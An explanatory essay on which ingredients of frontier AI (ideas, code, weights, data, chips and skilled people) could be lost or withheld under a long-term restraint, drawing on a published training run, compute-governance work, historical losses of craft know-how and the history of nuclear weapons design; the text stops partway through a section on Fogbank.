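# Which ingredients of frontier AI could be lost or withheld: ideas, code, weights, data, chips and skilled people

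## What is frontier AI made of, and what do "copyable" and "perishable" mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company makes one by running a learning program on a huge body of text for weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. A working system therefore depends on six ingredients: ideas, code, data, chips, skilled people and the weights themselves.

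The layers spread and wear out in very different ways, which matters for any attempt to restrain the technology. A pause of a few months only requires developers to stop temporarily. A lasting restraint, meaning a limit on advanced AI that should hold for decades, is harder. Unless everyone keeps complying voluntarily, at least one essential layer has to stay scarce, either because it wears out or because its holders can keep it from others. Whether any layer meets this condition is an open question.

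### One training run from start to finish

The largest AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so the best view of a training run comes from groups that publish nearly everything. The K2 Team, at the Institute of Foundation Models of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published this much about six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 379 billion weights. Its main weakness is expert-level science, but it beat one variant of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of working with software tools, so it is near enough to the frontier to show how frontier models are trained.

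The run begins with ideas. The K2 Team built on the transformer, a design for language models that researchers at Google published in 2017, and on the "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The flagship therefore uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights at a time. Other ideas concern how to train. In tests on small models, the best learning rate η (roughly, the size of the correction at each step) fell with the square root of the number of active weights N:

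η ∝ N^(−1/2)

So a model four times as large needs corrections about half the size. The team made such choices beforehand by testing on small models, because the main run uses most of the computing. It also borrowed from a competitor, setting its first target for the batch size (the amount of text per step) close to that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It then halved the target when smaller batches did better in its own small experiments.

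Code turns these ideas into instructions for machines. The K2 Team's training software splits the model across the eight chips in each server, spreads the text across all the servers, and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, about every 250 steps. The main run used 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of data, including web pages, program code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team's data pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training.

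The chips were Nvidia H200 processors. In each step they worked through about 34 million tokens. The model predicted every next token, and the software adjusted the weights so that the predictions would have come out slightly better. The flagship went through 450,000 such steps. Shorter stages followed, with more carefully chosen text, longer documents, and practice tasks that a program scored automatically. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, which gives

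6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for the main run, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers.

A smaller open model gives some idea of what such work costs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Olmo 3* that their model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That covers applying a recipe that mostly existed already, and the research behind the recipe would cost extra.

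Frontier AI also needs skilled people. During training of the K2 flagship, the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, kept jumping with little warning. Near step 199,555 it rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from the latest checkpoint, but the jump kept recurring at nearly the same place until a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past it. A little later, the run restarted from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback worked. The K2 Team deliberately left its monitoring program without a guard against such repeats, because repeated failure at one step is the signal for an engineer to step in and decide how far back to go.

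The result was a file of 758 gigabytes. An ordinary portable drive can hold it, but to produce text at a useful speed, the weights have to sit in the fast memory of AI chips. One H200 has 141 gigabytes of that memory, so it takes at least six of them just to hold the full file. Larger models need more. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3, firing a shot across the bow*, almost anyone with a current rack of AI chips can run it. Serving millions of users takes far more chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, yet running models for users takes up more of the world's AI computing than training them does.

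### The AI triad, and what it leaves out

The standard way to divide up these ingredients is into computing power, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan called these three the AI triad in 2020, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He wrote that "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Policy writers still use the triad. For example, *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) bases a plan for funding AI in poorer countries on it.

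The triad is too coarse to show what could be lost or withheld. Buchanan's main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which the essay described as a clever algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters. "Parameters" is another word for weights, so that description combines the method with the product of the training run, although someone can have one without the other. DeepSeek (2026) released the weights and code of its V4 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and use them. This makes them open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them. DeepSeek's documentation gives only the broad types of data used in the main training run, which were public material from the internet and datasets licensed from other firms, so someone who downloads V4 gets the weights without the text used to train them. Splitting "algorithms" into ideas and code is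 also useful, since a person can understand a method without having a program for it, or run a program without understanding the method.

The triad leaves out people. Velasco and colleagues call talent an essential enabler but build their framework without it, while Sastry and colleagues treat it as a secondary input. That is reasonable for a plan to fund data centres, but less so for a question about loss over decades, because every engineer now at work will retire in that time. Sastry and colleagues themselves give a good reason to include people: the inventors of the transformer added a new idea while using about as much data and computing power as had been available before.

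### Copyable, excludable, perishable

Something is copyable if it is easy to duplicate without taking anything from its present holder. Economists call such things non-rival. A bread recipe is copyable because a neighbour can write it out in two minutes and the owner still has it, but a loaf is not, because nobody else can eat what one person has eaten. A portrait is not copyable either, because although a skilled painter could duplicate it without harming the original, the work would take weeks.

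Something is excludable if its holder can in practice stop others from using it. A bicycle with a good lock is excludable, unlike a joke told at a party. A right that exists only on paper is not enough. The RSA encryption algorithm, for example, was not excludable. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict access to it in the 1970s and failed.

Something is perishable if it stops working or disappears unless someone maintains, replaces or practises it. Sourdough starter, the live culture that makes bread rise, is perishable because it dies if nobody feeds it. It is also copyable, because a spoonful can grow into a full jar in a neighbour's kitchen. The two properties are independent, so something that is easy to copy can still die out if everyone stops maintaining it.

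A thing perishes, or decays, when it stops doing what it once did, whereas it becomes obsolete when something better exists, even if it works as well as ever. GPT-3 is obsolete, but its original weights, run on suitable chips, would produce text as good as they did in 2020. If restraint stopped progress in AI, nothing more would become obsolete, but things that decay would continue to do so. The age at which owners usually replace a thing is therefore poor evidence of how long it would last if they could not replace it.

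Knowledge can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and send, such as the flagship's peak learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that a person gets by practice or from somebody who already has it, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. The K2 Team wrote part of an engineer's judgement into its monitoring program, which rolls the run back if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once in those steps. But those figures suit one run, and someone has to choose new ones when the usual range of the loss shifts. People also use trial and error where nobody can yet write down what to do. Ettinger and colleagues found so little theory about the later training stages that they ran each stage several times with different settings. Much of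 the best-known evidence on how far a technology depends on tacit knowledge comes from nuclear weapons.

### Four questions for every layer

Withholding something keeps it from spreading, while recall removes copies that have already spread. For example, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and at first offered the model only as a service, so outsiders could send it questions but could not get the weights. During that time, a single company could have withheld the weights by not publishing them. Moonshot then published them, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported. Anyone who now wanted to recall the weights would have to find the copies.

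With these terms in hand, the same four questions apply to every layer:

1. What does a copy cost?
2. How long does it survive if nobody tends it?
3. Can its holders withhold it before it spreads?
4. Can anyone recall it afterwards?

A "copy" is a second working instance, made by duplicating a file, manufacturing another chip, or teaching someone else what a skilled engineer knows how to do. "Untended" means without repair, replacement or practice. The questions about withholding and recall both concern excludability, but at different times, so their answers can differ. For example, a trade secret may be easy to withhold until it leaks, but hard to recall afterward.

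### Is computing power the exception?

Buchanan never thought the three parts of the triad equally important. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan called computing power "the fulcrum" and recalled urging policymakers in 2020 to stop focusing on data. Sastry and colleagues turned a similar view into a claim that evidence can test. They argued that computing power has four properties which make it governable:

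- It is detectable. A large training cluster contains thousands of chips and draws a great deal of power. One cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, they calculated, would use more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everybody else, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
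- A concentrated supply chain produces it. As of early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines for printing the finest circuits that only the Dutch company ASML built.

Data, algorithms and trained models, on their account, are intangible, non-rival and easily shared, and therefore hard to control. Their detailed ratings are more cautious than that summary:

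| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A trained model gets "medium" for excludability, presumably because a company can keep the weights on its own servers until it publishes them or someone steals them. Only algorithms get "low".

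Governments have already based policies on these properties, but it is still a hypothesis that they will last for decades. Sastry and colleagues list several developments that could weaken it: owners might hide data centres underground or inside other industrial sites, developers might learn to train across many scattered sites or on weaker chips, and the supply chain might become less concentrated. They also acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which needs especially large amounts of computing power, biases their analysis towards finding computing power important. The other half of the claim, that methods and weights are copyable, could also be weakened if, for instance, a company kept a valuable method or set of weights to itself for many years.

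Their comparison also has no row for how long anything lasts, so its ratings don't distinguish a chip that fails after some years from one that runs for fifty. That difference matters little for what Sastry and colleagues wanted to know, which was what a government could see and control, but it matters for a restraint meant to last decades.

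## When has technological know-how been lost?

Know-how can disappear without anyone trying to destroy it, but it seems rarely to vanish worldwide. In 2011 the technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed on American radio that no kind of technology had ever died out everywhere. Readers proposed counterexamples, such as eight-track tape players and the boarding planks of Roman warships, but each turned out to survive somewhere. Texts have survived much less well. According to *Technically Lost*, an essay on vanished inventions that retells Kelly's story, perhaps 98 to 99 per cent of the Greek and Roman literature written in the thousand years after the seventh century BC is gone.

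Kelly's test is easy to pass, since one hobbyist is enough to keep a technology alive. By a stricter test, a society has lost the know-how if it can no longer make the thing without rediscovering how. The loss is permanent unless someone rediscovers the know-how or outsiders can teach it, and recovery is often difficult.

### Tasmania's shrinking toolkit

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) recounts in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the islanders had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. They hunted with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, string bags and fishing spears with several prongs.

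Some of those tools may never have existed in Tasmania, so their absence doesn't prove a loss. The clearest evidence of a loss concerns bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. The bone tools stop around 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians may also have stopped making warm fitted clothing then, because they probably used some of the bone tools to make it.

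Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused fish that Europeans offered. Archaeologists disagree about what this means. Everett Bassett suggested that the earlier bones came from fish in the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich pointed out that seal bones continue in the later layers while fish bones do not, but he did not base his argument on fishing. None of the missing tools reappeared before Europeans arrived.

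### Henrich's model

Henrich's proposed explanation depends on how people copy each other. If every learner of a craft tries to imitate the best living practitioner, most will end up less skilled than that person, but a few will do better through luck or experiment. In a large group, someone will probably surpass the old master, giving the next generation a better example to follow. In a small group this is less likely, so skill can decline even though people are as clever and hard-working as before.

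Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, illustrated this with archery. A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. A typical novice falls 120 points short of the grandmaster, and the spread among novices is about 20 points. On the model's assumptions, the best of the 1,000 should score about 180, surpassing the grandmaster, while the best of only ten novices should score about 88.

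Those assumptions can be written down exactly. Let a be the gap between the master's skill and the most common result among the learners, b the spread among them, and N their number. Skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for record values. It has two convenient properties. Its average lies 0.577b above its most common value, and the best of N people lies, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above that value, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best person's lead over the average person is

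b(0.577 + ln N) − 0.577b = b ln N

If everyone copies the best person perfectly, average skill rises by this amount. But the average learner falls short of the master by a − 0.577b. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δz = b ln N − (a − 0.577b) = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Losses in copying lower skill, and having more learners raises it. Wider variation among their attempts also raises it, because the next generation copies only the best attempt and so inherits lucky mistakes without the bad ones.

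Skill holds steady when Δz is zero. Solving for N gives the critical population, below which the craft declines:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

A craft with a/b = 7 needs e^6.423, or about 600, learners, and a harder one with a/b = 9 needs e^8.423, or about 4,500. Each extra point of a/b multiplies the number needed by about 2.7.

Henrich estimated Tasmania's pool of learners at about 800. The island had roughly 4,000 people, but children and old people would not have been learning new crafts, and men and women did different work. If the pool had been 5,000 before the sea rose (a figure used only for illustration), the easier craft (a/b = 7) would have gone from gaining 2.1b per generation to gaining about 0.3b, and the harder one (a/b = 9) from gaining 0.1b to losing 1.7b. The same event can therefore make one craft decline while another only improves more slowly, which fits the finding that Tasmanian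 stone tools became smaller and finer during the island's isolation. The decline ends when people settle on simpler techniques that a small group can sustain. Good ideas might not return because, in the model, an inventive person can devise a better tool, but the improvement fades again if too few people learn it.

### Objections and replies

Henrich had not measured a or b for any real craft and hoped experimental archaeologists would. The figures of 600 and 4,500 therefore illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates of how many people a craft needs.

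Read, an early critic, argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their tasks. Practice takes time, so a simpler tool can be a sensible choice. On this view, people usually drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or their technology, rather than because they have too few experts.

Henrich replied by comparing foraging peoples. He took the most complex tool in each of four categories, such as weapons and traps, and added up their parts. Of six factors describing environment, movement and diet, only a measure of temperature helped to predict the total. It predicted 27.4 parts for Tasmania, which had 7. The Tiwi, who lived on isolated islands off northern Australia, had 6 parts against a predicted 14.6. But the people of Groote Eylandt, which had the same temperature score and regular contact with the mainland, came close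 to their predicted total. This is good evidence that isolation matters, but it rests on only a few peoples, and one of them doesn't fit well. The Andaman Islanders, 80 miles off the coast of Asia, had more complex tools than predicted, and Henrich had only hints that they had been in contact with outsiders.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They wrote that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If crafts were lost because they were hard to copy, the baskets and canoes should have disappeared before the bone points. Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that learners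 seek out the best practitioner. In simulations where people copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, population size made no difference to skill. They also counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and six of these found that it had no effect on cultural complexity.

The reply from Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, deals well with the objection about parents. If learners copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time, and otherwise copy a parent, the equation becomes

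Δz = p[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

A small p slows the change, but the critical population stays the same unless p is exactly zero, which seems unlikely in practice. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn first from their parents but also from great hunters. Henrich and colleagues objected that the six negative studies had used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information, which may be far larger for groups in close contact with their neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because contact is difficult to measure for peoples of the past. They gave no answer on the bone points and left Tasmania for a separate paper.

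Other evidence is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But larger societies also have more specialists, which could produce the same pattern without Henrich's mechanism. Several laboratory experiments have found that larger groups build up more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, people making paper planes improved over successive generations when each could learn from one predecessor, but not when each could learn from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded their memory.

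Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model, since the one well-documented loss there was of a simple craft. The general mechanism is still plausible, and its most useful part is the definition of N as the number of people who can learn a craft from one another. The craft's safety depends on that number, which may be far larger or smaller than the local population.

### How the Polar Inuit got their kayaks back

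In 1818 the British explorer John Ross met a small group of people in north-western Greenland who believed that they were alone in the universe (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018, *Introducing the North Water*). These people, the Polar Inuit or Inughuit, had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears), though their ancestors had brought kayaks to the region several centuries earlier.

The loss was probably recent. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated pieces of caribou antler from a kayak found in the area in 1921, and concluded that local people kayaked until shortly before the colonial period. Some researchers think they stopped because an epidemic killed the people who knew how to make the equipment, while others blame a shortage of driftwood as the climate cooled. *Forgetting*, an archaeological article on how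 societies lose knowledge, favours the epidemic explanation, because epidemics and famines are known to have devastated other small Arctic communities, and because people short of wood could still have made bows from other materials. This evidence is indirect, but the point about bows is strong.

The Polar Inuit relearned lost skills from outsiders. In the early 1860s a man called Qillarsuaq reached them after a long journey from Baffin Island in Canada. According to Hastrup and colleagues, about sixteen Baffin Islanders taught the Polar Inuit to make and use kayaks, bows and leisters (pronged fishing spears) again. The knowledge had survived among relatives across the water, and a few teachers were enough to restore it.

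The people of the Torres Islands, in the south-west Pacific, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only flimsy bamboo rafts, which were useless for fishing. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost the skill of canoe-building. By the mid-nineteenth century some had begun to build canoes again, but Henrich notes that these were cruder than the old ones and could not reach other island groups. The anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers, who studied such cases a century ago, attributed the losses to the deaths of the few craftsmen who knew how to build canoes.

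### Greek fire, Damascus steel, Roman concrete and the F-1

The most famous lost technologies come from much larger societies, and popular accounts often exaggerate what disappeared.

Greek fire was a liquid that the Byzantine Empire used to burn enemy ships. The Byzantines kept the recipe so secret that it was eventually lost, and historians still argue about the ingredients. The loss may well be permanent, because even a correct reconstruction would be hard to confirm without a sample or a reliable recipe. It matters little in practice, however, because later incendiary weapons do the same job.

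Damascus steel, or wootz, was famous for blades with a wavy surface pattern. Metallurgists now understand its chemistry fairly well, including its carbon content and the network of hard carbide particles inside it. Some modern smiths have come close to the old blades, but *Technically Lost* reports that nobody can reproduce the steel reliably, partly because the original ores ran out. Those ores contained traces of vanadium, molybdenum and chromium, which the old smiths could not detect. A smith could therefore have followed the traditional procedure on new ore and got a worse blade without knowing why. Modern steels still match or surpass wootz in quality.

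Roman builders made a marine concrete from lime and volcanic ash that hardened under water, and some of their harbour works still stand. The architect Vitruvius wrote down the ingredients and proportions in the first century BC, and his book survived, so the basic recipe was never completely lost. Builders largely stopped using it, though, probably in part because they built fewer great harbours after the western empire fell. Modern engineers had other cements, but for a long time they could not fully explain why the Roman concrete lasted so well, which recent research seems to have done.

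The F-1 engine powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. NASA kept the engine's design documents and blueprints, despite a popular story that it threw them away. But *Technically Lost* reports that engineers who returned to the F-1 in 2013 had to re-engineer almost all of it. The original team had developed the engine by repeated trial and did not fully understand some aspects of its performance. Many of the parts and assembly tools were unique to the engine, and ordinary modern components often wouldn't work in their place. NASA engineers did fire one section of an old engine, the gas generator that drives its pumps, but the project did not build a complete new engine. The drawings were useful, but NASA would still have had to spend a lot of money and time to rebuild the engine.

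### Six conditions that recur

Six conditions recur in these cases: few practitioners, secrecy, no adequate written account, no remaining demand, lost materials and a long gap in practice. Each was also present in cases where people kept the know-how or soon made up for what was missing, so none is enough on its own to cause a loss.

Canoe-building died out in the Banks Islands because too few people practised it. But small Inuit groups elsewhere kept making an intricate sealing harpoon, which *Forgetting* cites as evidence against the idea that complex tools need large populations. These groups travelled widely, and even members of a small foraging band deal with many hundreds of people over a lifetime. A craft with few practitioners is most at risk when they are also cut off from others who share it. Even a large society can lose a skill if only a few specialists have it. The model in *Cultural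 specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that dividing crafts among guilds lets a society support more techniques but makes each one easier to lose. Its example is the Norse colony in Greenland, which never had more than several thousand people and may have been too small to sustain its specialists once its links with other Norse settlements failed.

Secrecy contributed to the loss of the recipe for Greek fire and, for a time, the method of making Fogbank, a material in American nuclear warheads. McDonald's lost the recipe for its "special sauce" after changing it in 1991, and in 2004 had to reconstruct it with a supplier. By contrast, the Zildjian family has guarded its method for making cymbals since the seventeenth century, and the family firm still sells them, because the family never stopped production and always trained a successor. A secret method is fragile because if production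 stops or no successor is trained, nobody outside can help to recover it.

Preserving know-how depends less on writing than one might expect. Tasmanian toolmakers had no writing, yet they passed on stone-working for thousands of years and improved it. The F-1 engine's enormous written record left out much of what its builders knew. A text can also fail because its writers don't know which part of a method makes it effective. The Royal Navy had adopted lemon juice against scurvy by 1799, but in 1860 it switched to an ineffective substitute, and doctors had to rediscover the cure in the early twentieth century. The navy had plenty of lemons, thousands of sailors who needed the cure and no reason to keep it secret, but it did not know that vitamin C was what prevented scurvy.

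When demand vanishes, production usually stops, and workers move on or retire. Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, and the exact chemistry was soon lost. A group called the Impossible Project later worked out a replacement. But even a little demand can keep a craft going. Kelly pointed out that hand spinning still thrives in Bolivia, though machines took over most of the world's spinning long ago.

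The loss of a material was decisive for Damascus steel. It also held back Dhaka muslin, a fine cotton cloth from Bengal, until researchers rediscovered the rare cotton plant it needed. More often people find a substitute. The makers of ritonavir, an HIV drug, could no longer produce its original crystal form because microscopic seeds of another form had contaminated every factory, but they restored the drug's effect by other means. Few, if any, materials have run out worldwide without anyone finding a replacement.

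A gap in practice harms tacit knowledge most. In some of the modern cases in *Technically Lost*, the skills and the industrial base deteriorated within little more than a decade of a production line closing. A much longer gap does not always make the loss permanent. In 1987 shipbuilders launched a full-size working trireme, the oared warship of ancient Athens, although nobody had built one for well over a thousand years. They had no original plans, so they could not check every detail, but they recovered the ability to build a ship of that kind.

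These conditions are most dangerous together, and one often leads to another. When the Moon landings ended, so did demand for the F-1. The production line closed, and the people who could have explained the drawings scattered. Even then, the loss could be reversed at some expense. It is much rarer for a method to be lost permanently and never matched. *Technically Lost* gives one odd example, the technique that Girolamo Segato, a nineteenth-century Italian, used to turn corpses to stone.

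People are more likely to recover a lost method if somebody elsewhere still practises it, if documents or working examples survive, and if anyone wants it enough to pay for the work. They also have to remember that it existed. Between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, craftsmen in the Middle East printed texts from blocks and from cast tin plates. Later generations forgot this industry so completely that historians only recently learned of it.

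## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued in a 1995 paper that if people stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, the ability to do so could disappear. MacKenzie reprinted the paper in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They disagreed with a group of American defence scholars who had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire, which nobody can undo. The weapons do seem unlikely to be forgotten, because several governments employ people to look after them, the basic physics is in textbooks, and everybody knows that they work.

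### The argument, step by step

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge dies out unless people keep practising it and teaching it in person.
3. So after a long enough break, people could not simply copy the weapons from surviving drawings, instructions and specimens. They would have to reinvent them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested two generations as a long enough break, but they did not calculate that figure. They accepted that much of the explicit knowledge is permanently public and that somebody could build the weapons again. They argued that this would be hard, because re-creating a lost skill need not be easier than creating it the first time.

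The second step draws mainly on the work of the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s studied laboratories trying to build a new gas laser called the TEA laser. He found no laboratory that had got one working from written sources alone. The successful builders had all dealt with someone who had already made one. This is good evidence that contact helps a great deal, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, since a physicist who is stuck on a laser can visit a colleague and has little reason to spend years on trial and error. A government that wants a bomb may have nobody experienced to consult and strong reasons to keep trying.

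### What the bomb's designers knew

An atomic bomb works by bringing enough plutonium or enriched uranium together fast enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The simpler "gun" design shoots one piece of the metal into another. An implosion design uses a shell of ordinary explosive to squeeze the metal from all sides.

Physicists understood most of this before they had built anything, but they badly underestimated the work that remained. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting plutonium and moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

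Some of the difficulty came from missing facts. In 1944, for example, Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun design. A fact like that is easy to write down once someone has found it. Judging by the growth of Los Alamos therefore overstates how much of the knowledge was tacit, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that historians had not tried to separate the effects of missing facts from those of tacit knowledge.

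Their more direct evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual force of the explosion was within 25 per cent of it. Designers used their judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design but gave up. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

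Making the weapons took judgement too. For each type of weapon, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 queries a month about parts with small defects such as scratches, and its designers had to decide which defects mattered. In one bonding process, no instrument matched the human eye for judging when a metal surface was clean enough.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in claiming that computers could not replace experience. But the few who favoured a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the laboratories' computing specialists. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the witnesses had worked on compact, highly tuned warheads, in which small errors can ruin the result, whereas a large, crude bomb tolerates more error.

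### How the bomb spread

If drawings were enough, later countries should have built the bomb much faster than the first one did. They did not:

| Country | Began | First test | Years | Had staff from an earlier design team? | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
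| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description and diagram of the Nagasaki bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He at first asked for 70 people, which officials thought was a lot, and ended up needing many times that number.

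More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them from repeating the Americans' laborious work. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, and the British team twice changed the design it had meant to copy. In 1944 British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the weapons work alone employed more than 1,000.

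Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still took several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed, but had no bomb after about fifteen years. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled people, though Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also forced Iraq onto a harder route.

The dates in the table are a poor measure of how hard design is, because every one of these countries also had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium. That was a far larger job, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The first test by each new country seems to have succeeded, including those of the Soviet Union, France and China, whose designers had not worked with an earlier team. This counts against a strong version of the argument, because it means a determined state can develop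 the necessary skill without learning it from people who already have it, as several did within a decade.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested how far public information could take an "Nth country", the analysts' name for whichever state might get the bomb next. In May 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had any training in weapons work.

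*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) says the physicists could use anything in the open literature and could ask laboratory staff to run calculations or experiments for them. They had to make every request in writing, so that no weapons expert could accidentally give them a hint. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) mentions "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as the sort of leak the organisers feared.

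The team could have finished sooner by designing a gun-type uranium bomb, but chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They submitted the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Almost half of that effort went into reports and other documentation. In April 1967 the laboratory told them the result of a hypothetical test. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the declassified papers, Dobson later recalled learning that the bomb would have made an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima.

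The result is evidence against the idea that designing a basic bomb requires learning from an experienced designer. But Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design also thought the team had been too confident about the size of the explosion.

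More importantly, the experiment left out the work that had caused the historical programmes most of their practical trouble. Under its rules, the physicists were to assume that any material could be made in any shape. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), objected to headlines saying that students had "built" a bomb, because a paper design is a very small part of making one. The organisers knew this. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on.

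### Does the knowledge vanish or change form?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, made a different objection in 2007. He argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialities and changes form instead of vanishing. If so, the retirement of fifty designers would be a smaller loss than it sounds.

The first half of this argument is persuasive, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had already conceded much of it. Engineers at nuclear power stations learn how neutrons behave in reactor fuel, and other specialists study explosives for mining or conventional weapons. James Tuck, who suggested a key part of the implosion design at Los Alamos, had worked on armour-piercing charges. A world without nuclear weapons would probably keep many of these trades, so people rebuilding the bomb would not have to start from nothing.

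The second half is more doubtful, because knowledge can lose something when its form changes. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, its designers had to rely more on calculation. Some recalled that colleagues, especially younger ones, came to trust the computer programs too readily. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, a mistake they had not noticed during the pause. This cast doubt on many of the warheads then in service. Skill can therefore decay while the people who have it remain confident, and a country with old warheads and no tests might not know how much it had lost.

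### What happened with Fogbank

The United States needed a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, had kept few records of how its plants made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

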